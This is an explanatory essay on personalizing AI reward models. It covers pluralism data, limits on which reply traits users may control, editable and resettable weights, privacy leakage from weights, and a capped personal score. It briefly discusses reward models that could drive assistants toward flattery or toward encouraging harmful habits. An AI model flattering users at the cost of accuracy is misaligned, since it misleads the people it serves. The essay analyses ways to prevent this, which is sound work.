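On many questions, the majority has no claim to decide for everyone else. Of two people who write "I'm struggling with a loss", one may want a reply that affirms their faith and the other a secular one. Either reply affects only the person reading it. A pooled model can give both people the reply the majority prefers, which is not neutral. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, call the usual practice a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because alignment has typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people.

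The example about loss comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much shared defaults leave out. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each: a language model's default, a balanced reply, and two that expressed opposite values.

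The researchers scored the choices on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. In every country, people's scores spread widely around a balanced middle. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell on the side of secular values and autonomy, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

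This matters for factor models because people can choose only from the replies they are offered. Ordinarily sampled sets of four replies included a traditional one only 15% of the time, averaged across models. A factor for religious language can hardly emerge from such data, however many religious people make the choices. The researchers raised the figure to 60% by asking one model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values".

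They then fine-tuned models to favour each end of the two dimensions. With ordinary candidates, even ones from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models barely changed. With the diverse candidates, they beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge picked the preferred replies in training and graded the results, so the experiment shows what a method can learn from each set of candidates but doesn't test whether people would like the outcome.

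Zhang and colleagues used this way of writing candidates to build Community Alignment, which also supplies much of what PRISM lacks:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | 2,582 |

The overlap and the longer individual records should both make factors and weights easier to estimate. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend deploying a model tuned solely to one end of any of their dimensions, such as traditional values. They treat learning how people differ as a precondition for deciding what to do about those differences.

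The argument that personalization helps minorities is weaker if unusual users get the least accurate weights, which may happen. Kirk and colleagues also point out that minority communities may have to do the most work, since the defaults suit them least. These are reasons to collect better data and demand less of those users' time, but they don't justify leaving them with a model of average preferences.

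### The case for common ground

Suppose two neighbours ask their assistants about a plan for a flood wall. One hears mainly about the cost and the other about the homes at risk. Every sentence in the replies is true, and both neighbours like what they read. When they meet at the public hearing, each has missed the other's main consideration, and neither knows what the other read. A developer who measures each user's satisfaction separately would not detect this problem.

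Kirk and colleagues warn that such individual effects can add up to polarization and a loss of social cohesion. Tolety and colleagues are especially concerned about personalization that reinforces biases, because people increasingly depend on language models for knowledge. People can lose a shared starting point for an argument even if their opinions don't change, so the small effects on polarization in the feed experiments don't settle whether personalization harms social cohesion.

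*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people adapt their writing to an assistant while the assistant learns from theirs. If the updates have no personal component, all the assistants end up the same. With a personal component, differences between writers survive and are larger than under a shared model by a factor of 1/(1 − ρλ), where ρ is the degree of personalization and λ is how far people conform to the assistant. If both are 0.5, the differences are a third larger. Personalization therefore protects diversity, but each person still converges on a private norm shared with their own assistant.

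There is no direct evidence on whether personalized reward models isolate users. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalized assistants affect people over time, but it personalized them by putting summaries or personas into the prompt, and it cautions that personalized reward models could have different effects.

The case for minorities is strongest on language, manner and private values, where one person's choice does little harm to others, while the case for common ground is strongest on facts and public decisions. A sensible design can therefore give users a lot of freedom over some traits of a reply and almost none over others.

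### Which traits may vary

| Trait | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Length, tone, format, reading level | The user, freely |
| Examples and cultural references | The user, with inferred settings open to correction |
| Stance on contested values | The user, by explicit request and within published limits |
| Accuracy and candour | Fixed for everyone |
| Safety | A fixed minimum, to which the user may add |

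Kirk and colleagues would allow complete freedom to personalize attributes such as style and reading complexity, which pose few risks to others. Cultural references should get nearly as much freedom. Kirk and colleagues cite an earlier system that answered "what does a wedding look like?" with mainly Western and American references, and someone planning a wedding in Lagos has good reason to want different ones.

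A trait that looks like style can change the substance of a reply. *PersonaFactor* (2026) includes criteria that reward a reply for using sources and types of evidence the user is likely to trust, and for respecting beliefs in the user's history. This is helpful when an engineer gets a diagram instead of an anecdote, but the same criterion could reward citing a quack whom the user trusts. The user's trust should only guide the choice among sources independently judged sound.

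*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes an example about whether knowing that a user is creative should change a factual reply. One rationale supports adding analogies, and another supports keeping the answer the same. Both can be right, because analogies change the explanation but not the fact.

People differ in what hurts them, so safety needs a shared minimum rather than one level for everyone. *SafeCRS* (2026) uses 20 personal safety traits, such as an aversion to gore, in conversational recommenders. Users should be able to add restrictions for such traits, but not remove the protections that everyone else relies on.

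Candour is harder to define, because a patient may reasonably ask not to hear survival statistics, and an assistant shouldn't recite them anyway. A workable rule is that the assistant may leave out what the user has knowingly declined to hear, but may not create a false impression. It can tell the patient that it has left out the figures, but it can't say the outlook is good when it isn't.

### Who decides

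Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of bounds on personalization, and no level can override the one above it. The law is the highest level and rules out material such as incitement to genocide. Companies and developer communities then set their own limits on legal but risky or disputed behaviour. Users may personalize whatever remains, as far as the technology allows.

The 2023 version of the framework specifies more precisely who is responsible for what. The model's provider must enforce the legal restrictions. The provider or a company that builds an application on the model can add further restrictions (things the assistant must not do) or requirements (things it must do). For example, a school could buy an assistant, require it to cite sources, and let each pupil choose the tone.

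The weak point is the middle level, which leaves the hardest political choices to companies. Kirk and colleagues accept that one developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist positions. Switching assistants may help a dissatisfied user, but it doesn't protect people harmed by someone else's assistant. Companies should at least publish their rules and let outsiders contest them.

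In one of the 2023 framework's examples, an assistant is required to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as legalizing cannabis. This would combine two forms of pluralism, because user weights would govern the style of the reply and an Overton requirement would govern its content. The neighbours at the flood-wall hearing would each get an account in the style they like, and both accounts would cover the cost and the homes.

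### Seeing, editing, resetting and refusing weights

To make the weights understandable, a developer could show each user two sample replies and explain that the system expects them to prefer the shorter one. A written profile may be even easier to understand. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) stores a user's profile as three short texts: a summary of preferences, a few examples and a list of rules. Users can read and edit all three, and a length limit stops the profile from growing with their history. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tries to make the reward model's own components understandable, and reports strong personalization from five examples.

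When a user edits a personalized reward model to get cooler replies, the edit should take effect at once, because the user is the authority on that preference. Edits to a classifier call for more caution because they can be wrong about the world. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), a study of people who train a classifier, suggests sliders for changing the weights of features, but warns that applying people's edits exactly as given may not be desirable and proposes treating them as one signal among several.

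If the system treats a user's edit as just another signal, the user's past choices can outweigh it. The user in the earlier example chose the warmer reply in four of five comparisons and got a weight of 0.68. If that user moves the slider to −1, and the developer makes the penalty pull towards −1 instead of 0, the regression gives a weight of 0.22. The assistant then still favours warm replies, even though the user has explicitly asked for cool ones.

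To reset a user's personalization, the developer has to delete the user's old answers as well as set the weights to zero, because the next fit would otherwise restore the old weights. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues doubted that users could enforce rights to erasure and transparency against a large, opaque model. Keeping the personal part in a short, separate vector makes most of the erasure easy, but the shared factors may still carry traces of the deleted answers until the next retraining.

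Users who refuse personalization also need a default way to score replies. In a model that consists only of w·φ, setting their weights to zero gives every reply the same score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, suggest starting new users from the average of earlier users, which could also work for people who opt out. A separate term shared by all users would also provide a default. Either way, the developer should stop collecting data for the weights of users who opt out, since someone who refuses a profile presumably doesn't want one built and left unused.

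### What the weights reveal

A user's handful of weights can reveal private traits even though it holds far less than a full chat history, because it summarizes many choices, and choices correlate with those traits. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) describes how a recommender could exploit this. The recommender uses matrix factorization to infer a private yes-or-no attribute from a user's ratings alone, then picks each new item for the user to rate to make the inference as confident as possible. It asks few enough questions that the user doesn't notice.

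PReF chooses its questions using a similar calculation with a different goal. A developer could change the calculation to target uncertainty about a user's religion instead of their taste, and users would still see what looked like ordinary pairs of replies.

A user's weights on several factors can together reveal a trait that each weight only weakly predicts. Suppose two equally large groups differ on each factor by one standard deviation, and the factors vary independently within each group. Someone who knows a user's weight on one factor can guess the user's group correctly 69% of the time. With six factors, the figure is 89%. This works even if the factors have no names, because a program can learn the pattern from users who have disclosed the trait. The example is hypothetical, and the recommender attack doesn't show how much real reward-model weights would reveal. But they could reveal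 worse things than a demographic label, such as which users respond well to encouragement of harmful habits.

Adding noise offers some protection. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021) adds it to users' data and to the training objective to hide gender, age and occupation. The method satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on one person's data, and reportedly makes recommendations only slightly worse. Short weight vectors may be harder to protect. In the six-factor example, adding noise as large as the variation within each group would lower the guesser's success only from 89% to 81%, while making the weights much less useful.

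Storing the weights on the user's own device may work better. Barreto and colleagues note that a company can learn the shared factors centrally, while each user's device learns that user's weights with modest computing power. A phone could then hold the weights and choose among replies that the company sends. This would reduce the exposure but not end it, because the company would still learn something about the user whenever the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

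### A cap on the personal score

Barreto and colleagues suggest adding agreed measures such as safety and factuality to the factors. If those measures got ordinary user weights, the regression could give someone a negative weight on factuality. A safer design puts them in a common term c that is the same for everyone and limits the personal part:

score = c(x, y) + w·φ(x, y), with ‖w‖ ≤ 1.5.

‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If d is the factor difference between two replies, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the personal term can change the gap between their scores by at most ‖w‖ × ‖d‖. When ‖w‖ is at most 1.5 and d has length 1, that change is at most 1.5. An accurate reply that leads by 2 on the common term therefore stays ahead by at least 0.5, whatever the user's tastes.

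The guarantee depends on the lead and on the size of the factor difference:

| Accurate reply's lead on the common term | Length of d | Smallest possible lead overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |

The developer must therefore also fix the scale of the factors. Doubling every factor score and halving every weight changes no prediction, but it lets the personal term move the gap twice as far under the same cap. Limiting φ to a length of 0.5 for each reply would solve this, because the φ vectors of two replies could then never differ by more than 1. LoRe and PAL already restrict user weights in ways that keep ‖w‖ to at most 1. In one variant of PAL, Chen and colleagues also keep every factor between −1 and 1. But neither design has a separate common term that could give an accurate reply a lead for these limits to protect.

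Capping does little harm on matters of taste. User A's weights of (2, 0.5) have a length of 2.06, so the cap shrinks them to (1.46, 0.36). Their proportions stay the same, so when two replies tie on the common term, A still gets the one A prefers.

The guarantee covers the ranking, which is enough for best-of-N, but training or sampling according to the score can still produce the lower-ranked reply. If the assistant starts out equally likely to write either reply and the developer optimizes with k = 1, it would write the accurate one 88% of the time under the common term alone. If the personal term favors the other reply as strongly as the cap allows, that falls to 62%.

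### Why deleting a factor is weaker

A developer worried about flattery might prefer to find the agreement factor and delete it. But training may not have produced such a factor. Suppose a user has a weight of 1 on agreement and 0 on warmth, and the model has instead learned the sum and the difference of the two qualities. The user's taste then appears as

0.5 × (warmth + agreement) − 0.5 × (warmth − agreement) = agreement.

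Deleting the difference factor leaves 0.5 × (warmth + agreement). The user's reward model keeps half the weight on agreement and now also rewards warmth, for which the user never had a preference.

Deleting a correctly labelled agreement factor can still fail to stop flattery, because agreement may be correlated with other factors. In the earlier example of five answers that mixed warmth with agreement, the two factors each got a weight of 0.82. If the developer deletes agreement and refits the weights, the weight on warmth rises to 1.18. If warm drafts tend to agree with the user, choosing warmer drafts will still select more agreement.

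The cap applies to every combination of factors at once, so nobody has to identify the harmful factor. Rotating the factors leaves the lengths of w and d unchanged. The cap still allows flattery when two replies have similar values on the common term, so the developer still has to test whether replies change with the user's stated view.

### Objections to the common term

The most serious objection is that somebody has to define the common term, and the cap imposes that definition on everyone. If the developer uses a pooled reward model, a two-point lead may reflect the majority's taste rather than accuracy. A person who wants a religious condolence could then be denied one because their own weights can't overcome that lead, which is the problem personalization was supposed to solve.

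The common term should contain only what doesn't depend on taste, mainly accuracy and safety, and leave style to the user weights. Barreto and colleagues similarly recommend that instructions for collecting the data separate disagreement on subjective matters from the denial of facts. People will dispute the boundary in places, but a pooled assistant already has a common term, which its designers and annotators set and which applies to every trait. Writing the term down and narrowing it gives people something definite to challenge.

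Others will object that the cap is paternalistic. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues discuss, would permit personalization that hurts nobody else, and an adult who enjoys flattery may ask why a company should limit it. This objection is strong when the user makes an explicit request, and someone who asks for a pep talk should get one. It is weaker against limits on what a system infers from a few clicks, because the user has never chosen to give up accuracy for comfort and probably doesn't know it is happening.

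The common term can also be wrong. It may rest on outdated medical advice or penalize a dialect as careless writing, and the cap then prevents users' choices from outweighing the mistake. It makes more sense to shrink the common term's lead where the evidence is uncertain than to loosen the cap for everyone, which would let taste override correct judgments too. It also makes sense to give users a way to report errors that leads to a correction for everyone.

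The developer can also look for errors that nobody reports by logging each case in which the cap changed the chosen reply. If the cap changes the choice far more often for speakers of one dialect, reviewers should read those replies. Where the rejected reply was just as accurate and safe, the common term includes a preference that is only a matter of taste, and the developer should remove it.
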